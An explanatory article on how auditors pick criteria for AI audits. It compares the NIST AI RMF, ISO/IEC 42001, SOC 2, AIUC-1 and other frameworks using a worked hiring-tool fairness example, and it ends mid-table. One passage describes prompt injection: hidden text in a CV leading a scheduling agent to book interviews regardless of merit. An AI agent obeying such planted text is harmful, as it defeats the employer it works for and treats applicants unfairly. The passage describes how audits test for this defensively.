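# Choosing a reference standard, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, for an AI audit

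## What are audit criteria, and why does an AI audit have to choose them?

An AI audit examines an AI system or the company that builds or runs it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a set of requirements called the audit criteria, and reports the result. Most criteria come from a published document, the reference standard, which may be a law, a technical standard, a code of practice or a framework such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Criteria can also come from a company's own written promises. Legislators and accounting bodies settled the criteria for company accounts long ago, but AI has no criteria that the whole field accepts, so the auditor and the client (the company under audit, which usually pays for it) have to choose them.

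### The parts of an audit

Most of the vocabulary comes from two professions. One is the auditing of management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes with which an organisation pursues its objectives. Its auditors use *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known as ISO 19011, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems but allows their use in other audits if the auditors have the particular competence needed.

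Accountants who check something other than past financial results use ISAE 3000 (Revised), whose full title is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. The IAASB has since made a narrow amendment to the standard, on how auditors use the work of outside experts (IAASB, 2026).

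Suppose a software company sells a tool that screens job applications and either forwards each one to a recruiter or rejects it. Employers considering the tool want to know whether it treats men and women alike, so the company hires an auditor to find out.

IAASB identifies at least three parties to any such engagement. The software company is the responsible party because it is accountable for the tool. The auditor examines the tool. The employers are the intended users, meaning that the auditor expects them to use the report. Here the software company also requested the audit, though a regulator or a large customer could have done so instead.

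The subject matter is what the auditor examines, in this case the tool's decisions on the 1,800 people who applied through it between January and June. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, also uses a hiring algorithm's decisions as an example. It adds that the subject matter can instead be a process, such as whether a company has carried out a risk assessment.

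ISO defines audit criteria as a "set of requirements used as a reference against which objective evidence is compared". It lists management system standards, laws and an organisation's own policies among the possible sources, and it lets auditors combine them. Suppose the parties settle on a single criterion, that the tool must forward women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate at which it forwards men.

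The evidence might be the tool's log of applications and decisions, plus a sample that the auditor runs through the tool again. The tool forwarded 400 of 1,000 men (40 per cent) and 240 of 800 women (30 per cent). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the auditor records a finding of nonconformity. The conclusion is the auditor's overall result after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit. It is nearly the same as the finding when there is only one criterion, but if the tool fails three of forty criteria, the auditor has to judge how much those failures matter.

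The tool could pass on the same six months of data if the criterion were instead that it must forward qualified men and qualified women at equal rates. Suppose recruiters had read all 1,800 applications without seeing the tool's decisions and judged 400 of the men and 240 of the women to be qualified. If the tool had forwarded 360 of those men and 216 of those women, or 90 per cent of each group, it would pass. IAASB makes the same point with customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. It says that without suitable criteria, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

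### What makes a criterion suitable

Under ISAE 3000, an accountant must determine before taking a job that the client's proposed criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users will be able to see them. If the criteria fall short and the parties cannot fix them, the accountant must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An accountant who discovers the problem after accepting the work must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

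Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. For example, the criterion "The tool processes each application within two seconds" is easy to test but useless to an employer who wants to know whether the tool discriminates.

Criteria are complete when they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those users' decisions. If the screening tool discards any file it cannot read before scoring the rest, a criterion that compares men and women only among the scored applications is incomplete, because it leaves out the discarded ones.

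The language of AI ethics tends to fall short on reliability. Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "The tool is fair" fails because one auditor could read it as equal treatment of all applicants and another as equal treatment of the qualified ones, and they would draw opposite conclusions from the figures above. IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. For rules taken from a law or regulation, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that the auditor ask whether two materially different accounts of the same subject matter could both count as properly prepared under the rule. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to serve as a criterion by itself.

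A neutral criterion is free from bias. Suppose the software company calculates its own ratio as 0.75 and only then proposes a threshold of 75 per cent. The threshold is precise and any auditor could apply it, but it is biased because the company chose it to fit its own result.

A criterion can fail on understandability even when it meets every other requirement. "The equalised-odds difference on the held-out set stays below 0.05" is a sound statistical criterion that a second data scientist could check, but a personnel manager deciding whether to buy the tool cannot tell what it rules out. Adding a plain sentence saying that the tool makes mistakes about equally often for men and women would fix most of the problem.

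Auditors use professional judgement to decide how much weight to give each quality, and criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the general public. If only some of the subject matter has suitable criteria, IAASB also allows the auditor to examine just that part. For example, an auditor could report on selection rates by sex and leave aside a promise to "respect the dignity of candidates", as long as readers can see that the report does not cover the whole tool.

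### Four services that go by the name of audit

In 2025 the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY surveyed policies on the assessment of AI. Their paper, *AI assessments*, notes that policy texts use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and several other words interchangeably, and that some people stretch "audit" to cover investigative journalism. The software company could buy any of four quite different services and call it an audit.

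| Service | What the client receives | Where the criteria come in |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance engagement | A written conclusion on whether the tool's decisions met the criteria, in wording that signals how much confidence the auditor has | The auditor must find them suitable before starting |
| Certification | A certificate stating that, for example, the company's system for managing AI meets the requirements of a named standard | The named standard supplies them |
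| Agreed-upon procedures | Factual findings, such as "we compared 50 log entries with recruiters' records and 48 matched", with no opinion | The parties agree on the steps, and the reader draws the conclusion |
| Technical evaluation | A measurement, such as "the tool forwarded women at 75 per cent of the rate for men" | None are needed until somebody asks whether the number is good enough |

Agreed-upon procedures and assurance differ in who controls the work, though an accountant may do both and both end in a report. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides which procedures to perform and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. With agreed-upon procedures, the steps are fixed in advance, so an auditor who has agreed to compare 50 log entries is finished after comparing them.

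Technical evaluations are easy to mistake for audits because laws sometimes call them audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, and ACCA and EY describe the method as calculating selection or scoring rates across categories such as race, ethnicity and sex. A selection rate is a measurement that becomes an audit finding once someone has set a minimum acceptable rate.

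Certification raises a different problem, which is what the certificate covers. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate against it concerns the company's policies and processes, and an employer should not read it as a finding about how the screening tool treated last spring's applicants. ACCA and EY also describe an assurance engagement in which an accountant uses ISAE 3000 for the method and ISO/IEC 42001 for the criteria.

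Accountants have a commercial interest in distinguishing between these services, because they sell assurance in the strict sense. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports on a joint paper in which the American and Canadian accounting bodies point out that consultancies and internal audit teams also offer "assurance", and may not follow the same professional standards. The distinction is still useful, because a buyer who mistakes a list of measurements for an opinion has misunderstood what the provider is willing to vouch for.

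### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher of the two, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion such as "In our opinion, the tool met the criterion." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and states only that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the tool failed the criterion.

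For the screening tool, limited assurance might mean asking the engineers how the tool compiles its logs and checking that the monthly totals look plausible. Reasonable assurance would probably mean testing the controls that protect the logs from alteration, rerunning a larger sample of applications and comparing the results with employers' records. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because, according to the IAASB, auditors test samples, internal controls have limits, most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and auditors use judgement at every stage.

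Limited assurance ranges from just above the point where it adds something "clearly more than inconsequential" to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance, and the IAASB does not expect auditors to quantify it. The report therefore has to summarize the procedures, and a reader who skips the summary cannot know how much work the auditor did to reach the conclusion.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa. An auditor who finds "the tool is fair" too vague for reasonable assurance therefore cannot offer limited assurance on it instead.

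### Why the AI auditor has to choose

A financial auditor seldom has to discuss with a client which criteria to use. ICAEW gives International Financial Reporting Standards as the criteria for financial statements. A standard-setting board writes these rules, and many countries require listed companies to follow them. The auditor and client may disagree about whether the company applied the revenue rule correctly, but they do not negotiate the rule itself. IAASB calls such criteria "established". Unless there are signs to the contrary, it presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent process and they meet the users' needs.

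AI auditors have few established criteria to use. When the American and Canadian accounting bodies released a joint paper in July 2025 (announced in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, 2025), they listed the lack of suitable criteria among the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance, according to Accounting Today. ACCA and EY similarly concluded in their survey that standards are underdeveloped and that vague or subjective criteria can make it difficult to provide assurance at all. Even on a question as narrow as bias in hiring, they found that New York City's measurement requirements differed from those in Colorado and Illinois law. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) said that standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors were still nascent.

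The accounting standard-setters have no early remedy planned. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), updated in March, contains no project on AI assurance. It adds some information-gathering on "other subject matter-specific assurance engagements", but its only example is the tagging of digital financial reports. Even a new assurance standard might not close the gap. ISO 19011 and ISAE 3000 cover how to audit, and neither sets a requirement for how a screening tool should treat applicants. A version of ISAE 3000 written for AI could improve the auditor's method without specifying what to test the tool against.

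A partial exception is PS 861, a voluntary standard for auditing AI systems from the German institute of public auditors, which contains criteria for assessing ethical, legal, traceability, security and performance requirements. However, it is a national standard written mainly for auditors in Germany. Some practitioners also think the difficulty is overstated. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written while auditors were still waiting for the harmonised standard on assessing systems under the EU's AI Act, argues that a structured, risk-based approach already allows effective audits. That seems right, but an auditor who works from risks still has to decide which risks count and how much of each is acceptable, which amounts to choosing criteria.

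In practice, the parties choose from existing documents. The Journal of Accountancy mentions two that auditors can use to evaluate an AI system, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Choosing one may not be enough. ICAEW warns that even ISO/IEC 27001, a well-established information security standard, is not suitable as criteria on its own, and that somebody first has to convert it into control objectives specific to the company under audit.

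## Which reference standards can an AI audit use, and how do they differ?

As of late 2026, an auditor can realistically draw criteria for an AI audit from seven published documents. They are meant for different readers, so the auditor cannot use them all in the same way.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and an organisation can obtain a certificate against it. SOC 2 is an examination of a service provider's controls over its customers' data, based on criteria owned by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants. AIUC-1, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a certification standard for AI agents, which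 are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending emails or changing records.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for cloud-based AI services. Two more frameworks come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose members mostly audit the organisations that employ them.

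The table shows who owns each document, whether it covers an organisation or an AI system, whether it states requirements or advice, whether it sets pass marks (figures or grades the subject matter must reach), and whether anyone vets the auditors.

| Reference standard | Owner | Covers | Requirements or advice | Pass marks | Who vets the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | NIST, a US federal agency | An organisation's risk management and its AI systems | Advice | None | Nobody |
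| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | The organisation | Requirements | None for the AI system; the client sets its own | National accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | A service provider's controls | Criteria that the controls must meet | None for the AI system | US states license the accountants |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | Requirements | Technical tests, with weaknesses ranked by severity | AIUC |
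| AI Controls Matrix | CSA | Cloud-based AI services and the companies behind them | Control objectives | None | Nobody for a self-assessment |
| GAO framework | GAO | Both an organisation and its AI systems | Advice, with audit procedures | None | Nobody specifically for AI |
| IIA framework | IIA | The organisation | Advice | None | Nobody specifically for AI |

The column on pass marks is nearly empty. None of these documents would give the auditor of the screening tool a minimum ratio between the rates at which the tool forwards women and men. Dhiman (2026) similarly notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

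### Certification against ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants a certificate first chooses the certificate's scope. The seller of the screening tool might choose "development and supply of our recruitment software" and leave out a chatbot that another department runs, so the certificate would not cover the chatbot. Within the scope, the company has to meet every requirement in the main body of the standard, including those on leadership, risk assessment, staff competence and internal audit. It also has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

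The company has more freedom with Annex A, the standard's list of controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as keeping a record of where training data came from, and Dhiman counts 38 of them under nine objectives. The company decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks its list against the annex for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, explaining why it included or left out each control. It may also add controls of its own.

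Suppose the company includes the control on the origin of data, because it trained the tool on past applications, but leaves out the control on suppliers because it "builds everything in-house". If the auditor discovers that the tool sends every CV to another firm's language model to extract the job history, the auditor should not accept that reason. Much of the argument between auditors and clients about criteria is over this document. Because companies can leave out controls, two certified companies may have quite different sets, so a customer comparing them should ask to see both statements.

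The certification body audits in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the scope, the policies, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, sample records and check that the controls work as the documents describe. They grade each nonconformity as major or minor. The company has to correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is usually enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

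The company's own documents largely determine whether this process would catch the screening tool's ratio of 0.75. If its fairness policy set a floor of 0.80 and nobody reacted when the logs showed 0.75, the auditors would record a nonconformity because the company had not followed its policy. If the floor were 0.70, the company could be certified with the same tool, unless the auditors found that the floor conflicted with the law or with the company's assessment of the tool's effects on applicants.

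In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) examines certification bodies and accredits those it finds competent. According to Sensiba, a US accounting firm, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, so a buyer has to look for the accreditation body's mark.

Those early accreditations came before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025. It adds to the requirements for certification bodies in a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body must show that its auditors and the people who review their work understand both AI and management systems. It must also follow set rules to calculate how many days an audit needs, which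 makes it harder to win clients by offering an implausibly short audit.

### SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certificates

Many software companies already have a SOC 2 report because their business customers ask for one. In a SOC examination, accountants evaluate whether a service provider has suitable controls over customer data and whether those controls work (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). For SOC 2 they use AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security and, if the client chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The client designs and describes its controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months.

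For the screening tool, an accountant might take 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts promptly. All 25 could pass and the tool could still forward women at three quarters of the men's rate, because the standard SOC 2 criteria cover how the company handles data and runs the service. The same podcast notes that technology vendors have entered the SOC 2 business, which has led to promises of "fast and easy" reports, and a quick examination may barely test the criteria.

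AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported the start of a public consultation in October, and AICPA is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

AIUC-1 is meant for risks that arise when software acts on its own. Suppose the company adds an agent that emails applicants and books their interviews. A SOC 2 examination could establish who is allowed to change the agent's settings, but it would not normally test whether an applicant could hide text in a CV that makes the agent book an interview regardless of qualifications. An AIUC-1 audit includes tests for this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection.

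The accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its AI products. According to CFO Dive, KPMG said the product went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. These tests examine the system itself much more directly than anything in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But the number of tests mainly shows how much effort went in. A customer would also want to know how often each attack succeeded and what failure rate AIUC accepts.

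AIUC is unusual in that it owns the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors who use it, and offers insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to want demanding tests. But AIUC also gains when more firms seek certificates, and no outside accreditation body oversees its choice of auditors as ANAB does for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, a US audit firm that works with both standards, describes a consortium behind AIUC-1 of more than 60 security leaders from large companies. They bring expertise and, as likely buyers of AI agents, have an interest in strict requirements, but they do not represent job applicants or other people affected by the agents.

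In October 2026 AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's own magazine. The magazine calls it an "assurance certification", but assurance and certification are separate services that normally produce different documents. A company invited to join the pilot should therefore ask whether an accountant will sign an opinion, at what level of assurance, and against which criteria.

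AICPA's involvement could give AIUC-1 some of the outside oversight it lacks, because accountants answer to a licensing authority and must follow professional standards that AIUC does not control. The choice of tests and thresholds would still depend on AIUC's technical work.

### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, from data security to the supply chain, which makes it much more detailed than ISO/IEC 42001, which has 38 controls. A control objective states what a safeguard should achieve and lets the company decide how to achieve it.

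The matrix is especially useful when several companies share responsibility for one product. The screening tool might run on one firm's servers and use another firm's language model, while the seller writes only the part that scores applicants. CSA assigns controls to the parties in such a chain, so the auditor can decide which controls to test at the seller and which need evidence from its suppliers.

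Companies can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and post the answers in CSA's public STAR Registry. An auditor could use this self-assessment as the subject matter of an audit and test whether the answers are true.

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to the registry. Emil Bender Lassen, who leads AIUC's work on the standard, said that this "helps reduce complexity". The change puts more of a supplier's credentials in one place, but a buyer still has to check whether an entry is based on the supplier's own answers or on an outside audit, and which standard the auditor used.

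### Frameworks for public and internal auditors

GAO published its AI accountability framework in June 2021, before the current AI version of any other document in the table. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under each, GAO lists good practices, with questions for auditors to ask and procedures for answering them.

If a federal agency used the screening tool, GAO's auditors could ask how the agency checked that the training data represented its applicants, read the supporting documents, and ask why the agency chose its performance measures. GAO's framework covers both individual systems and the agency as a whole, so the auditors could trace a weak result back to the people who approved the tool. They would still need a criterion for what counts as weak. Public auditors can often take one from legislation or the agency's own rules, but a private auditor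 working for a software company may not have that option.

The IIA's framework starts from how responsibility is divided inside an organisation. The board oversees AI, management runs it and deals with the risks, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The framework advises internal auditors on what to examine at each level. For example, the software company's internal auditors could use it to find that nobody had been reading the monthly selection rates.

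Employers who are thinking of buying the tool will give little weight to a report by the software company's employees, however thorough it is. The intended users of an internal audit are usually the company's directors. For an outside audit, both frameworks are better as guides to planning and evidence than as the only source of criteria, because neither has requirements that a client can pass or fail.

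### What a crosswalk loses

Standards bodies and consultants publish crosswalks to help companies that follow several standards avoid collecting the same evidence more than once. A crosswalk is a table that matches passages in one standard with the closest passages in another. NIST has published some that relate the AI RMF to international standards.

An August 2026 paper by Dhiman sorts the contents of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring. Under data governance, it groups Article 10 of the AI Act with the data controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and the parts of the AI RMF on describing and measuring a system. The paper proposes keeping a single register of controls, with each entry linked to its sources and to the evidence for it. A bank with a credit-scoring system could then use the same bias evaluation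 and decision logs for certification, internal risk work and legal compliance.

However, Dhiman warns that many crosswalks make the standards look interchangeable. The requirements in the data row, for example, differ. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires that the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system be relevant to its purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The corresponding control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to define its own requirements for data quality and make sure that its data meet them.

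Suppose the seller of the screening tool trained it on 50,000 old applications. Its written requirement for data quality is that fewer than 1 per cent of records may have a missing field, and only 0.4 per cent do, so the company meets the ISO control as far as this requirement goes. But women sent in 12 per cent of the training applications and 44 per cent of those the tool handled between January and June. An auditor who applied Article 10 would ask whether the training data sufficiently represent the people the tool now screens, and the company would struggle to show that they do. Both passages concern data quality, as the crosswalk indicates, but an auditor who treated a pass on one as a pass on the other would miss this problem.

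ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ partly because ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, while the AI Act governs particular systems. A company-wide data procedure does not prove that any one product's dataset is good enough, or vice versa. Dhiman therefore describes the mapping as many-to-many, since one requirement may need several pieces of evidence from different places.

The documents also differ on what makes a system risky. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the screening tool would normally fall into that class even if careful testing found few errors. Someone using the AI RMF would measure the risk in context and might call it modest. Dhiman recommends recording each verdict separately and never averaging them, so that a good test result cannot obscure a legal duty. A certificate does not prove compliance with the Act. Only European harmonised standards, once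 adopted, will create a legal presumption of conformity.

Dhiman built this scheme by comparing documents and has not yet tried it on a portfolio of real systems, so the expected reduction in duplicated work has not been measured. The warning about lost meaning is better supported, because anyone can check it by comparing two clauses. A sensible auditor would use a crosswalk to find existing evidence, then return to the original wording to decide whether that evidence is enough.

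### Whether AI needs an audit standards board

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that adding more AI auditing standards does harm, because separate efforts will produce inconsistent documents that few people heed. They also argue that AI changes too quickly for any fixed document to stay useful. They propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and standards and keep them up to date, comparing AI with aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting, where standing institutions maintain the rules. They also want auditors to examine the whole process of developing a system as well as the finished product.

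Later events support part of the argument. Several of the documents in the table appeared or changed after 2023, and they increasingly refer to one another. CSA, for example, helped to develop AIUC-1 and now lists AIUC-1 certificates alongside assessments against its own matrix. With so many standards to choose from, a client can look for the one that is easiest for it to meet.

The established frameworks also show signs of ageing. Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits and so benefits from making this point, says they were written before AI agents became a mainstream concern for businesses. The dates support this, since NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023 and is now revising it.

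The opposing view is that existing institutions are sufficient. CPA Canada and AICPA argued in a joint paper in July 2025 that accountants can apply their existing assurance standards to AI. An opinion article in Accounting Today, *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, makes a related case. It describes independent verification as work by an outside examiner who has access to the records, applies a standard set by someone other than the examined company, and faces consequences for a wrong opinion. It argues that accountants already know how to specify these requirements. Neither text replies to Manheim and colleagues, and both advocate for a profession that would gain work if readers agreed.

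The accountants are persuasive about method, since a new board would not have to reinvent sampling, evidence or levels of assurance. AICPA's pilot with AIUC also shows that an old institution can move into a new field. The accountants are less persuasive about content, because general assurance standards don't specify what an AI system should be checked against. The opinion article acknowledges that AI assurance does not yet fully provide any of its four elements, and that companies help write the standards for their own systems.

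Faster updating can make certificates harder to compare, which would also be a problem under Manheim and colleagues' proposal. According to Sensiba, AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks. But certificates from March and November may rest on different requirements, so a customer comparing two suppliers has to check which edition each certificate used. A slower process reduces this problem and gives outsiders more time to object to a bad criterion.

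A board could manage this trade-off by keeping the main requirements stable and revising only the technical tests often. But it would need enough authority to make auditors and clients use the result. Without a law or large customers requiring its standards, it would only add an eighth option to the seven in the table.

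## Can a company be audited against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

Yes, but the framework is not enough by itself. NIST describes good outcomes in general terms and lets each organisation decide which to pursue, how to measure them and what result is good enough. An auditor who applies the framework as written will mostly learn whether the company did certain work and recorded it. The auditor and the client have to add metrics and thresholds to determine whether an AI system performs acceptably.

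### What the framework contains

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The first half defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

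Auditors work mainly with the second half, which NIST calls the Core. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Sets policies and responsibilities for AI risk | 6 | 19 | GOVERN 1.6: a way to keep an inventory of AI systems |
| MAP | Describes a system, its setting and the people it could affect | 5 | 18 | MAP 1.5: documented limits on how much risk to accept |
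| MEASURE | Tests and monitors the system for the risks found under MAP | 4 | 22 | MEASURE 2.11: an evaluation of fairness and bias |
| MANAGE | Decides what to do about those risks | 4 | 13 | MANAGE 1.1: a decision on whether to go ahead |
| Total | | 19 | 72 | |

The seller of the applicant-screening tool might note under MAP that the tool learned from old applications, few of which came from women. Under MEASURE, it would compare how often the tool forwards women's and men's applications. Under MANAGE, it would decide whether to retrain the tool, restrict its use or leave it unchanged. GOVERN covers the policies behind this work and the people responsible for it. NIST expects most users to start with MAP once their governance is in place, but allows any order.

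Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, and many of these outcomes concern records. MEASURE 2, the category on evaluating systems for the seven characteristics, has 13 subcategories, and 10 of them include the word "documented". Those are fairly easy to audit because an auditor can ask for the document, but the document may record a bad result.

The Playbook, one of two companion documents that add detail to the framework, is an online collection of suggested actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and NIST planned to update it often. An auditor can use it to work out what evidence to request, but should not record a nonconformity merely because a company ignored one of its suggestions.

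The second is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a summary by an organisation that commented on the draft, the profile covers 12 risks and more than 200 actions. It would be relevant to the screening tool if the tool sent each CV to a language model to extract the job history, since the model might invent an employer or leave one out. It is less useful for the part of the tool that scores applicants.

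### What NIST leaves to the organisation

NIST intends the framework for voluntary use and says that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear to achieve its aims. If a law, a regulator or a profession has set a limit, the organisation should follow it. Otherwise, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement, and lists the lack of agreement on how to measure AI risk as an obstacle to managing it.

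The actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may apply all the subcategories or only some. A company that applies 15 of the 72 can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework. A customer who hears this claim should ask which subcategories the company applies and who chose them.

This freedom makes sense because the framework has to suit a hospital, a bank and a ten-person software firm. A single limit on acceptable error would be too strict for some of their systems and too lax for others. But an auditor needs to know in advance what would count as a failure, and guidance this flexible seldom makes that clear.

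The framework also has no rules for issuing a certificate, and NIST does not accredit anyone to check companies against it. It does leave room for outside auditors. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving people who did not build the system, who can be internal experts, independent assessors or both. A consultancy could still sell a "NIST AI RMF certificate", but it would decide what to test and how strictly, so a buyer would have to read its criteria to know what the certificate means. The requirements behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are at least the same for every company.

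### Turning MEASURE 2.11 into a test

The outcome in MEASURE 2.11 is that fairness and bias, as the organisation identified them under MAP, "are evaluated and results are documented". An auditor can turn this into a usable criterion for the screening tool in six steps.

**MEASURE 2.11 depends on what the company identified under MAP.** It covers only the fairness problems that the company has already found. If the company's notes mention age and disability but not sex, it could satisfy the subcategory by evaluating those two and writing up the results, without comparing women with men. The auditor should therefore start with MAP 1.1, which covers the system's users and its possible effects, and MAP 5.1, which covers how likely and how large each effect is. An obvious omission there is itself a finding, and it means that a pass on MEASURE 2.11 would be weak evidence that the system is fair.

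**The parties have to agree on the system and period to be audited.** "The screening tool" is too loose a description, because the company may change the scoring model every few weeks and let each employer choose its own cut-off score. Suppose the parties settle on version 4 of the tool, as one employer used it to fill warehouse jobs between January and June. It screened 800 applicants, 500 men and 300 women. The parties also have to decide how to treat applicants whose files the tool could not read, and here they count them as not forwarded.

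**The criterion should name the groups to compare.** This example compares men and women. A fuller audit would add race, age and disability, and perhaps combinations such as older women, though a combined group may be too small to give a stable figure. The company also needs a lawful way to learn each applicant's group. If it relies on a voluntary question, the criterion should state how the auditor treats applicants who don't answer.

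**Choose a metric.** The parties pick the selection-rate ratio, which is the percentage of women forwarded divided by the percentage of men forwarded. The tool forwarded 200 of the 500 men and 90 of the 300 women:

- men: 200 / 500 = 40 per cent
- women: 90 / 300 = 30 per cent
- ratio: 30 / 40 = 0.75

The ratio is simple, but it doesn't account for qualifications, and a company can manipulate it. If the tool had forwarded six more women, chosen at random, the ratio would have risen to 0.80 without the tool getting any better at assessing applicants. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify such measures, and that a system with fairly balanced results may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. An auditor concerned about this would add an accessibility criterion, because selection rates for men and women can't be used to detect the problem.

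**Set a threshold.** The parties choose 0.80, a figure familiar from a rule of thumb in US guidelines on employee selection from 1978. It does not come from the AI RMF. They also have to say whether the threshold applies to the observed ratio or allows for chance. The log covers all 800 applicants, so there is no sampling error in a statement about what happened to them. Chance does matter if the auditor wants to say how the tool tends to treat applicants like these. A common method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

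√((1 − 0.40) / 200 + (1 − 0.30) / 90) ≈ 0.104

This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.92 for the ratio. If the tool fails only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, it passes with its observed ratio of 0.75. If it passes only when the whole interval lies above 0.80, it fails, and with this many applicants it would fail even at an observed ratio of 0.90. To keep the test simple, the parties use the observed ratio instead of the interval and limit the conclusion to these 800 people.

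**Name the evidence and write the pass rule.** The auditor will need the full decision log, the applicants' answers to the question about sex, the company's notes from MAP and its own dated evaluation. Rerunning a sample of applications through version 4 would show whether the log matches what the tool does. The finished rule might read as follows:

*For warehouse jobs at this employer between 1 January and 30 June, the percentage of women whom version 4 of the tool forwarded, divided by the percentage of men, is at least 0.80. The auditor calculates both percentages from the full log and counts unreadable files as not forwarded. Applicants who did not state their sex are left out of the ratio, and the report gives their number.*

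A second auditor with the same log should reach the same result. The parties supplied almost everything that makes this possible, because NIST provided only the topic and the expectation of a documented evaluation.

### One ratio, three verdicts

The result now depends on which criterion the parties adopted.

| Criterion | Who set the bar | Verdict on a ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.11 as NIST wrote it | Nobody | Met, if the company evaluated fairness and documented the result |
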